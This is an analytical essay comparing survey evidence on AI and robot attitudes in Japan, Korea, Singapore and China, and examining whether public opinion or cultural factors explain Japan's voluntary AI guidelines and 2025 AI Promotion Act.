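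A requirement to disclose AI use is one of the few specific rules that pollsters have asked about in several East Asian countries. In the 2025 Ipsos poll, 85% of Koreans and 83% of Singaporeans agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. In Japan 66% agreed, the lowest share among the 30 countries polled.

In a separate survey of 21 countries for Google, Ipsos (2026) asked people to choose whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. In Korea 70% chose advancing these fields and 30% chose protecting industries. The split was 67% to 33% in Japan and 53% to 47% in Singapore, and the survey did not cover China. The results appear in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute.

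The question set medical advances against the protection of industries and did not mention protecting people from harm, so these figures are weak evidence that Koreans and Japanese want light regulation. A Korean who wants strict safety tests for medical AI would have good reason to choose the first option. The answers are therefore consistent with the finding that about two-thirds of Koreans and Japanese want AI regulated.

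### Trust in governments to regulate AI

People who want regulation may still doubt that their government will do it well. In 2025 Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore 81% did, the highest share of any country. Koreans split almost evenly, with 46% trusting their government and 47% not. In Japan 32% trusted the government, 51% did not and 17% gave no opinion. Only the United States had a lower share than Japan, at 31%.

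Pew asked a similar question at about the same time and found higher levels of trust in both countries that the two polls share. In Japan, 41% had a lot of trust or some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, 39% had little or none and 21% were unsure. In Korea, 55% had at least some trust, 29% did not and 15% were unsure. Pew's scale may account for the higher levels, since "some trust" is easier to agree with than a plain statement of trust in the government. But Korea was 14 points ahead of Japan in both polls, so the difference between the two countries probably doesn't depend on the wording.

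Pew also found that people in Japan were about as likely to trust the United States (41%) or the European Union (43%) to regulate AI effectively as they were to trust their own country (41%). Koreans trusted the United States (58%) slightly more than their own country. Few people in either country trusted China (7% in Japan and 21% in Korea).

Trust in a regulator partly reflects people's views of AI and of the governing party. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted their country's regulation more in 19 of the 25 countries. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most countries. Political events may have affected the Korean results, because the National Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024 and the Constitutional Court removed him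 from office on 4 April 2025, the last day of Ipsos's fieldwork.

Neither poll has a comparable figure for China. Pew did not survey China or Singapore in 2025. Ipsos collected Chinese data that year and gave some of it to Stanford HAI, but Stanford HAI's chart of trust in governments leaves China out. The closest substitute comes from Gillespie and colleagues, who asked about confidence in governments to develop and use AI in the public interest. China and Singapore were among six countries where between 65% and 90% of people had at least moderate confidence, while in Japan at least half had little or none. However, people may trust a government to develop and use AI without trusting it to regulate companies.

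### How attitudes have changed

Pew polled 20 publics about AI starting in October 2019, about three years before ChatGPT was released. Pew's Johnson and Tyson (2020) reported that Asian publics were generally more positive than others. According to BRINK News' *Asia-Pacific Embraces AI, While Other Countries Remain Wary*, 72% of Singaporeans, 69% of Koreans and 65% of Japanese thought AI was a good thing for society.

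The closest current equivalent is Ipsos's question about whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2026, Singapore (68%) and Korea (67%) were within a few points of their old Pew figures, but Japan was 15 points lower, at 50%. Japan's Ipsos figure has hardly changed since 2023, when it was 52%, and was 48% in both 2024 and 2025. Either Japanese opinion cooled before 2023 or the two questions measure different things, since Pew asked whether AI was good for society and Ipsos asks about products.

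Repeating the same question gives better evidence of change, and Ipsos surveys show a clear rise in nervousness about AI in Japan. The share of Japanese who said AI products made them nervous rose from 23% in 2023 to 25%, then 29%, then 31% in 2026. That is still low by international standards.

Gillespie and colleagues found a much sharper change when they compared their results with a survey that the same research programme had run in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In Japan, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems halved, from 43% to 21%, the largest fall in any of the 17 countries. Excitement rose only in Korea, from 57% to 75%. Average worry fell only in China, and the drop was small, from 2.6 to 2.4 on a five-point scale.

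Koreans also became more satisfied with their safeguards. Their average rating rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, more than in any other country. The rise might reflect publicity for the new AI law, but very few Koreans were aware of any AI rules, so some other change in mood could be responsible. Gillespie and colleagues questioned different people in 2022 and 2024 and warn that the comparison shows only broad trends.

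These shifts make it harder to treat attitudes to AI as a fixed feature of national culture. In 2022, people in Japan and Korea were about equally willing to rely on AI, both averaging about 4 on the seven-point scale. Two years later, the Japanese average had fallen to 3.3, while the Korean average was 4.1.

### Two polls that disagree about Japan

Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people in Japan felt worried about AI and only 37% felt excited. But a few months later, Ipsos found that 29% were nervous and 46% were excited.

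The polls' results differ partly because they count worry differently. Gillespie and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted everyone who felt "moderately", "very" or "extremely" worried, which includes the middle answer. Ipsos counted only people who agreed that AI products make them nervous. Someone who is moderately worried about AI might well disagree with that statement, and would then count as worried in the first poll but not in the second.

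The questions also cover different topics. Someone can see AI products as harmless and still worry about what AI will do to jobs or public life.

Gillespie and colleagues applied the cut-off to excitement as well as worry, so a habit of choosing the middle answer would have raised both figures. Japanese respondents were still nearly twice as likely to report worry as excitement, which suggests that the worry is real. In China, more than 80% were excited and 43% were worried.

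### Who answers these polls

Ipsos and Gillespie et al. both recruit respondents online, and Ipsos excludes people aged 75 or over, who make up about one in six people in Japan. People who join online panels use the internet more than average, and probably use AI more as well. The missing groups include the frail older people for whom Japanese companies design care robots.

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center telephoned nationally representative samples in Japan and Korea between January and April 2025 and asked whether the growing use of AI made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In Korea, 22% were mainly excited, 16% mainly concerned and 61% equally both. In Japan, the figures were 16%, 28% and 55%. Korea had the lowest share of mainly concerned people among the 25 countries surveyed, which agrees with the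 online polls. But mixed feelings were by far the most common answer in both countries, something the online polls' high figures for Korean excitement don't show.

In every recent comparison, Singapore's results come from online panels. Pew did not poll Singapore in 2025, so there is no telephone survey to check them against.

China's samples are the least representative. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 76% of the Chinese respondents had a university degree, while the 2020 census found that about 15% of the population had a college-level education. The respondents were also more urban than the country as a whole, and only 10% of them were over 65, compared with 17% of Chinese adults. The pattern of differences between countries stayed the same when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education. This makes comparisons between, say, Chinese and Japanese graduates more credible,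 but the adjustment can't make up for the near absence of farmers and older villagers from the sample.

### Opinion under censorship

Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise their government, even in an anonymous survey. This hesitation would affect answers about the state's safeguards more than answers about whether a chatbot is exciting, which have no political meaning. The finding that 69% of Chinese respondents called their safeguards adequate is therefore less reliable than Ipsos's finding that 83% were excited.

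Chinese respondents also had reservations about AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a short summary of the Chinese results, reports that 67% were concerned about negative outcomes from AI and 51% had experienced or seen some. The most common problem was inaccurate results, which 62% had come across. 70% were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have produced it. These answers suggest that people felt free to complain about AI, even if they were careful about what they said about the government.

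Censorship also affects what people know, and anonymous polling can't correct for that. If censors remove posts about a self-driving crash, people who never hear about it may answer a survey honestly but differently than they would have with a free press.

Some questions also mean different things in different countries. In the same survey, 58% of Chinese respondents were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections, although China has no competitive national elections. They may have been thinking of foreign elections, or they may have agreed with an alarming statement without thinking of any particular election. Either way, the same figure would mean something different in Korea.

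### Middle answers in Japan

In polls on AI, Japanese respondents choose neutral answers and "don't know" unusually often. In 2025 Ipsos asked whether companies that used AI to enhance product images would gain or lose people's trust. In Japan 59% said it would make no difference, compared with an average of 38%, and no other country was above 47%. In the survey for Google, 18% of Japanese respondents answered "don't know" about using AI for companionship, the highest share of any country and nearly twice the average. Folk and colleagues found Japanese adults more positive than Americans about chatbot companions, but many Japanese apparently have no settled view.

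This habit lowers Japan's score on any question where only agreement counts. Japan, France and Germany all averaged 3.5 on Gillespie and colleagues' seven-point trust scale, but 28% of the Japanese answered on the positive side and so counted as willing to trust AI, compared with about a third of the French and Germans. The same effect appears in trust in government. Excluding people who gave Ipsos no opinion raises the share who trust the government's regulation of AI from 32% to 39% in Japan and from 46% to 49% in Korea, and narrows the gap between the two countries from 14 points to about 11.

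Middle answers therefore exaggerate how far Japan lags behind other countries but do not explain the whole gap. Japan's average trust score of 3.5 is still well below Korea's 4.1, Singapore's 4.3 and China's 5.0.

A neutral answer is also hard to interpret. It could come from someone who has weighed AI's benefits and harms, someone who has never thought about AI, or someone who does not like to give strong opinions to strangers. This matters for the argument about regulation because only the first has an attitude that a government could follow.

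### The polls do not ask about robots

These polls are limited as evidence on the popular claim mainly because they hardly ever mention robots. Ipsos asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence". Pew's 2025 interviewers described AI as designed to learn tasks that people do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Gillespie and colleagues asked about AI in healthcare, but not about machines that lift patients out of bed. Most respondents probably thought of chatbots, search engines or phone apps.

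Pew's survey of 2019 and 2020 was an exception, since it asked separately about AI in general and about robots that automate jobs, a distinction readers could easily miss. BRINK News found the Asian enthusiasm for AI unsurprising partly because Korea and Singapore had the most robots per worker. But factory robots may run on fixed instructions and contain no AI, and a country can have many of them without its citizens forming any view of chatbots.

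The Ipsos and Melbourne results can thus be compared with each country's general rules for AI, but they have little bearing on its safety rules for robots. The robot studies can't fill this gap because their results for Japan conflict with each other, while the AI polls consistently place the Japanese below Koreans, Singaporeans and the Chinese on trust and excitement. No large poll has asked the same people in all four countries about both robots and AI regulation, so nobody knows whether people who like robots are more likely to want lighter rules.

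## Do religion and popular culture explain these attitudes?

Writers who think the Japanese love robots often attribute this to religion and comics. The religious explanation is techno-animism, scholars' term for the habit of seeing souls in machines and treating them as friends. Kureha's critique *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots", 2021) traces the idea to 1973, when the anthropologist Tadao Umesao told a design conference in Kyoto that Japan's gods now lived in machines and tools too. As evidence, he cited the New Year decorations people hung on their cars and the rice cakes they offered to their televisions.

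### The cultural argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Shinto, Japan's native religion, and Buddhism draw no sharp line between living and non-living things, whereas Christianity and Judaism set humans apart from the rest of creation.
2. People who grow up with the Eastern view easily imagine that a machine has something like a soul.
3. Friendly robots in Japanese comics and cartoons strengthened this habit, while Western films taught audiences to fear robots.
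4. The Japanese, and perhaps East Asians in general, therefore accept robots as partners.

Kitano's 2006 article *'Rinri'* focuses on the religious steps. In Shinto belief, the sun, mountains and trees have spirits, and Kitano writes that people later came to believe the same of tools. Owners in pre-modern Japan often marked a tool with their name and the date of its first use, when its spirit was thought to come into being. In December 2005, the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the industry's success.

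In Kitano's account, a tool shares its spirit with its owner, and a robot is likely to gain a spirit by serving somebody for many years. Kitano does not claim that robots have minds of their own. *Rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, means roughly the reasonable way to keep human relationships in order, and a robot can have a place in that order through its owner. Kitano expected that official guidelines would not mention spirits, but that belief in spirits would make robots easier to accept and practical guidelines easier to prepare. This is close to the popular claim about AI rules, but Kitano offered no survey evidence for it.

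Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on Aibo at Sony, argued in 2004 that Westerners understand what is human by comparing themselves with machines, so each cleverer machine unsettles them, while the comparison matters less to the Japanese. Yam and colleagues make a similar argument and add that people who believe in human superiority may see machines as a rival group that threatens both their jobs and their sense of being special.

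The best-known fictional robots in this argument are Astro Boy, a heroic robot boy who first appeared in 1952, and Doraemon, a robot cat who has lived with a Japanese family in comics since 1969. Yam and colleagues contrast them with *The Terminator*. Astro Boy's creator, Osamu Tezuka, also linked robots to Buddhism. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes him as saying that "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us".

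Kureha objects that people can believe a thing has a soul without liking it. Someone who hits a faulty television treats it as if it were alive, but not kindly. Japanese folklore includes old tools that acquire spirits and then curse people. In a 2016 study that Kureha cites, children abused a robot in public even though they saw it as humanlike. Even if the Japanese are unusually animist, that does not mean they are unusually fond of robots.

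Kureha also doubts that the Japanese have traditionally lived in harmony with nature, an assumption behind much writing on techno-animism. Historians have found that people cut down so much of Japan's forest that bare hills were common from the late sixteenth century until modern times. Forests survived because the shogunate and villages restricted felling and planted trees for practical reasons.

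### Tool or partner?

Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, compared Korea, China and Japan by asking whether people there treat AI and robots as tools or as partners. Gal drew on policy documents, academic writing, local customs and popular culture, and did not cover Singapore. Heath (2020), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports the placings:

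- Korea is at the tool end. Its official guidelines put humans above machines and warn against "antisocial" AI, although Korean television dramas often cast robots as friends, relatives and lovers.
- China's government and companies also see AI mainly as a tool. Some Chinese academics go further and propose mutual respect between people and AI, including privacy for the AI. A robot monk called Xian'er has more than a million followers on social media.
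- Japan is at the partner end because of its academic thought, customs and popular culture. Owners have held religious rites for broken Aibos, for example.

In Gal's account, Japanese policy differs from Japanese culture. Gal found that the government's AI principles were moving towards treating AI as a tool, partly to match the international debate, and a Cabinet Office council warned against depending too much on AI and robots. If Gal is right, officials in all three countries described AI as a tool, regardless of how television dramas portrayed it.

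Gal's classification also fits poorly with survey results. Gal describes Japan as seeing AI and robots as partners, but Japan is the least excited about AI of the three countries. Almost all the Koreans in Lee and Šabanović's study wanted robots to have social roles, although Gal describes Korea as seeing them as tools. Gal examined material produced by officials, academics and scriptwriters, which may not reflect how the public feels.

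### Does belief in spirits predict acceptance?

Kureha cites two surveys, from 1999 and 2020, in which Japanese students were more likely than British, Irish or American students to say that objects can have souls. Kureha therefore accepts that the Japanese may be distinctively animist in the beliefs they consciously express, but rejects the claim that they are distinctively friendly to robots.

The largest test of whether such beliefs matter is *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants rated 13 short scenes of someone mistreating a robot, for example by shooting pellets at one in the woods, from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). The paper calls the resulting score "moral care". The survey also measured religious belief,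 attendance at religious sites, animism (including the tendency to see human qualities in things) and anthropocentrism, the view that humans rank above everything else.

The Japanese objected more to the mistreatment than the Americans did, by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized difference. Animism predicted moral care in Japan. People one standard deviation more animist scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on moral care, other things being equal. In the United States the coefficient was slightly negative (−0.06). Anthropocentrism had a clear negative effect among Americans (−0.22) and little effect among the Japanese. Religious belief had a small positive effect in Japan (0.08) and a small negative one in the United States (−0.07), but neither remained significant in the best-fitting model, which included animism and anthropocentrism.

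These results support only part of the cultural argument. The two countries' average scores for animism did not differ significantly, so greater animism does not explain why the Japanese objected more to harming robots. Ikari and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to anthropocentrism, which was stronger in the United States. This fits Kaplan's explanation, which is about the West, better than Kitano's. However, Ikari and colleagues left out questions about gods in nature because they were too close to Shinto, and these might have shown a difference. They also measured whether people think it wrong to harm a robot, which is different from whether people want robots to care for their relatives.

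The Japanese participants did not report significantly more contact with robots and robot-related media than the Americans did, which weakens the argument from Astro Boy. Ikari and colleagues suggest that the Japanese may not have counted characters such as Doraemon as robots. Popular fiction is also less divided by country than the argument requires. For *AI人工物に対する意識と個人の心理的態度の関係*, a study of attitudes to AI in Japan and Sweden, Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju (2022) looked up films and series about AI in a database for Japan and Europe, and the lists mostly overlapped. The titles they chose included *The Terminator* and *Wall-E*, which has a lovable robot hero.

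Koga and colleagues surveyed 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden to test explanations of attitudes to AI, using the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale with "AI" in place of "robots". To measure animism, they asked whether various things had life, including a mosquito, the sea, the respondent's own car and AI. They also asked about fear of unemployment, how popular culture portrays AI, familiarity with AI, and closeness and privacy. They looked at how these answers related to attitudes within each country because their samples were not representative enough to compare national averages.

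Koga and colleagues found more similarities than differences between Japan and Sweden in these patterns, which is evidence against the idea that Japanese culture gives people a special relationship with machines. But most of the Japanese respondents were recruited through university and academic networks, their median age group was 18 to 25, and the Swedish sample of 137 was too small to rule out moderate differences.

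### Did the state and industry create the robot culture?

Robertson and Šabanović trace much of Japan's robot culture to the institutions that promote robots. Kitano's article shows how committed the government was to promoting them. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry expected the robot industry to be worth up to 6.2 trillion yen by 2025, and Kitano was involved in several government robot projects.

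According to Kureha, Robertson's evidence includes the city of Nanto's decision in 2011 to give the seal robot PARO a family register, the official record of a Japanese family. Foreigners cannot have their own register unless they take Japanese nationality, however long they have lived in Japan. Robertson concludes that Japanese institutions favour whatever belongs to the nation, human or robot, and that promoting familiar robots went together with reluctance to accept immigrant workers. When Robertson asked Japanese roboticists about women's work, some cut the question short by calling it a Western way of thinking. Robertson argues that the contrast between Japan and the West also protects conservative policies from criticism.

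Job security may also explain why Japan introduced industrial robots so calmly in the 1980s. Writers often mention that factory workers gave robots names, but Kureha points out that large companies also offered lifetime employment, so workers had less reason to fear replacement. MacDorman and colleagues noted that Japanese companies tended to retrain workers instead of dismissing them. Kureha warns that the next wave of robots may meet more resistance because the lifetime employment system has since broken down.

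People can be sincere when they credit spirits and cartoons for their attitudes. For *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford thesis, Gray (2026) interviewed Japanese roboticists and members of a campaign that gives stickers to shops that welcome customers' robots. Many of those interviewed in 2025 cited Shinto, Buddhism and friendly fictional robots as reasons for their openness. An older man who lives with a companion robot said Doraemon had made the idea seem normal. He felt that the robot had a heart, but added that a computer had created it. Gray argues that critics are too quick to debunk these explanations, since people act on them when they build robots and welcome them into their shops. But Gray interviewed enthusiasts, so the interviews don't show how the rest of the country feels.

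The critics' account would explain why the Japanese professors in MacDorman and colleagues' study appeared to like robots more on the questionnaire than on the implicit test. Ikari and colleagues accept that promotion might partly explain why Japanese participants objected more to mistreating robots, but point out that it cannot explain why Americans who put humans first cared less about robots.

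### Why Japan is lukewarm about AI

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article on AI pessimism hardly mentions culture. It suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, distrust of institutions and low use of AI.

The economic explanation is that people who expect hard times notice a new technology's risks more than its benefits. In an earlier analysis of the Swedish and Japanese data, people who feared losing work to AI viewed it more negatively. In another study, the economist Masayuki Morikawa found that such fears were stronger among younger Japanese workers and those on non-standard contracts, who lack the protection that lifetime employment once gave.

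Distrust matters because the government and large companies are promoting AI, and many Japanese people trust neither. The article compares this with the My Number identity card, which the government promoted despite persistent public criticism. In a 2023 poll, 66% of respondents wanted the government to drop or postpone its plan to use the card for health insurance. The market research company Edelman found in 2025 that people in countries with widespread grievances against elites tend to distrust AI.

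Low use leaves people with little experience of what AI can do for them. In a 2024 government white paper, about 40% gave "not necessary in my life" as a reason for not using generative AI, and more than 40% said they did not know how to use it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30 to 55% in the other countries with comparable data. According to the article, people who are pessimistic about AI also have less reason to try it, so their pessimism may partly explain the low use.

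The article gathers evidence for each cause but doesn't test them against one another. The polls from the other countries provide a rough test. The economic explanation fits them worst, since Koreans are gloomy about jobs but excited about AI. Distrust fits better. Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI much more than Koreans did, and Koreans trusted theirs more than the Japanese did. Willingness to trust AI itself followed the same order, though three countries are too few to prove a link.

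Low use fits the low excitement and nervousness about AI that Japanese respondents report in the Ipsos polls, since people who see no need for AI have little reason to feel either. It does not explain why willingness to rely on AI halved between 2022 and 2024, because more people must have tried chatbots as they became widely available. Job fears and distrust might explain the fall if the new chatbots made AI's effects seem closer, but nobody has shown that they did.

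### Which account fits better?

Religion does not explain attitudes to AI well. Shinto is specific to Japan, but people in Korea, Singapore and China are more excited about AI and more willing to trust it than people in Japan. Buddhism has followers in all four countries, so it cannot easily explain why Japan differs from the other three. Neither religion changed between 2022 and 2024, when Japanese trust in AI fell sharply.

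A defender of techno-animism could reply that the theory was always about robots. On Kitano's account, an owner might come to feel that a robot dog has a spirit after years together, but has no reason to feel this about a program that a foreign company runs on distant servers. The same public could then love robots and still be lukewarm about AI. But on this reading, the theory no longer explains light rules for AI software, or why Japanese adults were more positive than Americans about chatbot companions, which have no body to house a spirit.

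Distrust and low use explain Japan's attitude to AI better than Shinto or Astro Boy does, though the evidence for them is only correlational. Culture probably does affect how some people treat the robots they live with and how wrong they think it is to harm one, but the robot studies found no consistent Japanese fondness for robots in general. The puzzle of why Japan loves robots but doubts AI therefore comes largely from mistaking the country's reputation, which its government and companies helped to build, for what its people feel.

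## Did public opinion lead Japan to rely on voluntary AI guidelines?

Public opinion probably did not lead Japan to rely on voluntary AI guidelines. The government chose this approach in 2019, when the public was fairly positive about AI, and kept it after the public had become more doubtful. When officials explained the choice at length in 2024 and 2025, they described the Japanese public as anxious about AI and defended voluntary guidelines for reasons other than public opinion.

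### From principles to guidelines

On 29 March 2019 the Japanese government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a statement of values such as privacy, fairness and accountability. The government's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) still cites them. In January 2022 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued governance guidelines on how companies could apply the principles. In April 2024 it and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications replaced those guidelines and two older sets with the AI Guidelines for Business, which cover everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business. None of these documents carries a penalty.

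Japan's AI policy stayed much the same while public opinion changed. Some months after the 2019 principles, Pew found that 65% of Japanese people thought AI was good for society, so voluntary rules coincided with favourable public opinion at that point. That had changed by 2023, when a poll by the news agency Kyodo found that 69.4% wanted stricter regulation of AI development. This poll is the source of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's figure of "around 70%". The 2024 guidelines were still voluntary.

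In early 2024, four lawyers and a professor volunteering in a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed legal duties for developers of the most advanced AI. Their *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI* (2024) pointed out that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal rules for such models. Two months later the party's project team on AI published its *AI White Paper 2024*, whose subtitle set the goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. The white paper had one chapter on competitiveness and another on safety. The goal has shaped Japanese policy ever since, and the party adopted it before the government's own experts began to discuss a law.

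### The survey behind the 13% and the 77%

Those experts made up the AI Institutional Study Group, which the government's AI Strategic Council set up in July 2024 to consider whether Japan needed AI legislation. The council adopted the group's draft *Interim Report* (2024) on 26 December 2024 and the final version (2025) on 4 February 2025. Both prefaces include public opinion figures. The group wrote that only 13% of Japanese respondents thought they could use AI safely under current rules and laws, and that 77% thought AI needed regulation.

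The group took both figures from *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the earlier study by KPMG and Gillespie and colleagues, who were then at the University of Queensland. The researchers surveyed 17,193 people in 17 countries through online panels in September and October 2022, including about 1,000 in Japan. Japan's 13% was the lowest of any country surveyed. Its 77% was in the middle of the range, somewhat above the overall 71%.

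The group showed this survey alongside three others in a figure labelled as a survey of attitudes to generative AI. The others came from the accounting firm PwC, the market research company Cross Marketing and GLOCOM, a research institute at the International University of Japan.

| Survey | Who answered | What the study group drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2022 | About 1,000 adults in each of 17 countries | In Japan, 13% thought current rules made AI safe to use and 77% wanted regulation |
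| PwC, 2023 | 331 respondents in Japan and 1,014 in the United States, asked about their companies | Japanese companies worried more about unstable quality, opaque processes and fake content |
| Cross Marketing, 2023 | 620 people who were undecided about using generative AI or did not want to | Monitoring, a way to tell fact from falsehood, and privacy rules were each reasons to start using it for 22% |
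| GLOCOM, 2024 | 4,000 people | 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against AI misuse and crime |

The KPMG survey is weak evidence on this question because it ended before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, which the LDP's 2023 draft white paper describes as the shock that began a new era of AI. For questions on trust and governance, Gillespie and colleagues asked each person to think about either AI in general or one of four uses: healthcare, public security, hiring and staff evaluation, or product recommendations. The 77% figure therefore reflects views of AI before people could have tried a modern chatbot, and it does not measure attitudes toward robots. Kyodo's poll came after ChatGPT, but the study group did not include it.

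The group also combined survey findings from companies and the public. It wrote that people in Japan saw risks in unstable quality and opaque processes and wanted stronger legal measures against misuse. The concerns about quality and opacity came from PwC's survey of companies, while the demand for legal measures came from GLOCOM's survey of the public. Microsoft complained during the public consultation that the sentence mixed two different issues and could mislead readers, but the group kept it in the final version.

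The group did not cite figures from the same KPMG survey that would have helped its case for guidelines that rely on companies. In that survey, 61% of Japanese respondents favoured regulation by industry and 55% regulation by government, and 47% had little or no trust in the government to develop, use or manage AI. The omission suggests the group was not trying to show that the public wanted soft law.

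The data were more than two years old when the final report came out. In the later survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 68% of Japanese respondents wanted regulation and 23% thought the safeguards were adequate. Demand for regulation had apparently eased a little, although Japan had passed no AI law in the meantime.

### The official reasons for soft law

The study group argued for soft law by comparing it with rules that carry penalties. It accepted that penalties let the authorities force companies to comply, but said such rules may hold back the field they regulate. Rules that restrict people's rights also have to be clear, so lawmakers need time to work out whom they should cover. The group argued that guidelines can follow the technology and international events more quickly and do less harm to innovation. It admitted that their main weakness is that the government may have to depend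 on what companies choose to do.

The group also described Japanese companies as unusually careful to obey the law. Faced with new regulation, they might hesitate more than necessary to research or launch new services. The group feared that this would damage Japan's international competitiveness because AI develops so quickly. It concluded that the government should respect companies' autonomy and use legal restrictions only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work.

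The group also said that existing laws already covered many of the harms. It listed the criminal law on defamation and fraud for deepfakes, the Copyright Act for copied works, and vehicle and medical device laws for faulty products that contain AI. It listed no relevant law for the possibility that humans lose control of AGI. The group justified legislation that would leave the guidelines voluntary by arguing that a law without penalties could discipline companies to some extent just by stating their duties.

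This argument does not rely on public comfort with AI or robots. The December draft never mentions such comfort, and refers to robotics only in a list of fields where Japan should use AI, alongside medicine and disaster prevention. The final version gives the same reasons for preferring soft law. The only national trait the group cited is the caution of Japanese companies, which is nearly the opposite of the easygoing attitude in the popular claim. The group named loss of control of AGI as a risk and could have said that few Japanese feared it, but it did not mention the calm public that Ichikawa describes.

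The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) doubted the argument about caution. In the consultation, it pointed out that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the argument should not rest on the habits of Japanese firms. The group that wrote the report had noted the same fact elsewhere in it, adding that officials might find it hard to get foreign companies to comply. In reply to JEITA, the group said only that it had received the opinion and that policymakers might refer to it later.

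### What the public told the study group

The government invited comments on the draft interim report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. According to the secretariat's *Results of the Public Consultation on the Draft Interim Report* (2025), 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 comments and 38 organisations sent 340. Almost a quarter of the individuals' comments concerned the section on laws and soft law, more than any other section.

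According to the secretariat's list of main views, individuals said that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and that Japan needed rules with penalties. They objected that AI was imitating artists' work without permission and wanted developers to have to disclose their training data. They also wanted measures such as electronic watermarks to protect people from pornographic and defamatory deepfakes. Organisations mostly wanted light investigations and certification, clear definitions and rules that matched those abroad. Google and Microsoft supported giving preference to existing laws and voluntary measures.

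These commenters are not representative of the Japanese public, and many were concerned about copyright. But their views matched the poll results on whether the government should do more.

The consultation changed the text. In response to individuals who wanted penalties, the group added more detail about the government's future guidelines, which it said should consider ways to reduce inappropriate output, risk disclosure by developers, and suitable transparency about training data. It also added three criminal cases to show that existing law already worked: a pornographic video with a celebrity's face, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud that used AI-generated women.

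The timetable left little room for the consultation to change the government's approach. At the council's meeting on 26 December, the day before the consultation opened, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to submit a bill soon (Jiji Press, 2024). A Cabinet Office drafting note shows that officials were settling the wording of individual articles on 20 January, three days before the consultation closed. On 4 February Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, who had earlier led the LDP's project team on AI, told the council that the aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country would not waver, according to the minutes (2025).

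### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act (Law No. 53 of 2025) in May 2025. As its full title indicates, the law mainly promotes AI research, development and use. Under the four basic principles in the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, Japan should keep its ability to develop AI and make the industry more competitive, coordinate work from basic research to everyday use, ensure that people develop and use AI transparently and properly, and take a leading part in international cooperation.

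Most of the Act's duties fall on the state, which has to write a national plan for AI, set up a headquarters that includes the whole Cabinet, and prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with the government's measures (Article 7), and citizens are asked to deepen their understanding of AI and take an interest in it (Article 8). Under Article 16, the state can collect information about AI, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and then give companies guidance, advice and information.

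A company that refuses to cooperate breaks a legal duty but faces no fine, order or loss of licence under the Act. Officials can ask again, offer advice or tell the public what they have learned. If the company's AI also causes harm, victims and prosecutors can use other laws, such as product liability or fraud laws, as they could before 2025.

In November 2026, a government working group recorded that some businesses had not cooperated with state investigations under Article 16, according to a report by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) on the outline for revising the AI law. The working group did not identify the businesses or the investigations.

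### Did officials ignore the public?

Officials knew what the polls showed and chose voluntary rules anyway, which suggests that they may have ignored public opinion. The way they dealt with calls for penalties also supports this view. Later consultations were even shorter. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, complained in its comments on the revised Basic Plan that the government had allowed less than a week for responses. It asked for about a month, and said that the consultation on the guidelines under the Act had followed a similar process.

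The study group described low public confidence in existing rules and noted that Europe and America had considered AI-specific legislation while Japan had not. It wrote that the council set up the group in light of this situation. If this account is honest, public worry and foreign legislation together helped put a law on the agenda. Public worry did not determine what kind of law Japan would pass. Jacobs and Shapiro's "crafted talk", in which politicians use polls to sell a policy, is a less likely explanation, since such politicians do not usually quote a poll in which 77% want a stronger one.

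### Did the power to investigate meet the demand?

A kinder interpretation is that the government gave the public part of what it wanted. The state now has a legal basis for investigating serious incidents, and the study group wanted the state to inform the public so that people could recognise and choose safer AI systems. People who told GLOCOM that the government should do more about AI crime might welcome that. The KPMG figures on industry regulation also suggest that many of the 77% would accept rules that companies helped to write and enforce.

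The government did not present the power to investigate in this way, however. The study group wanted the power in law because officials cannot investigate AI without information from companies, including foreign ones. It did not say that investigations were a response to the 77%. Companies can also refuse to cooperate without consequence, so the power does little to address the concerns of people who think that current rules do not make AI safe. In Soroka and Wlezien's model, the Act made policy only slightly stricter, so a large gap should have remained between the rules people had and the rules they wanted.

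### Was public worry an obstacle to adoption?

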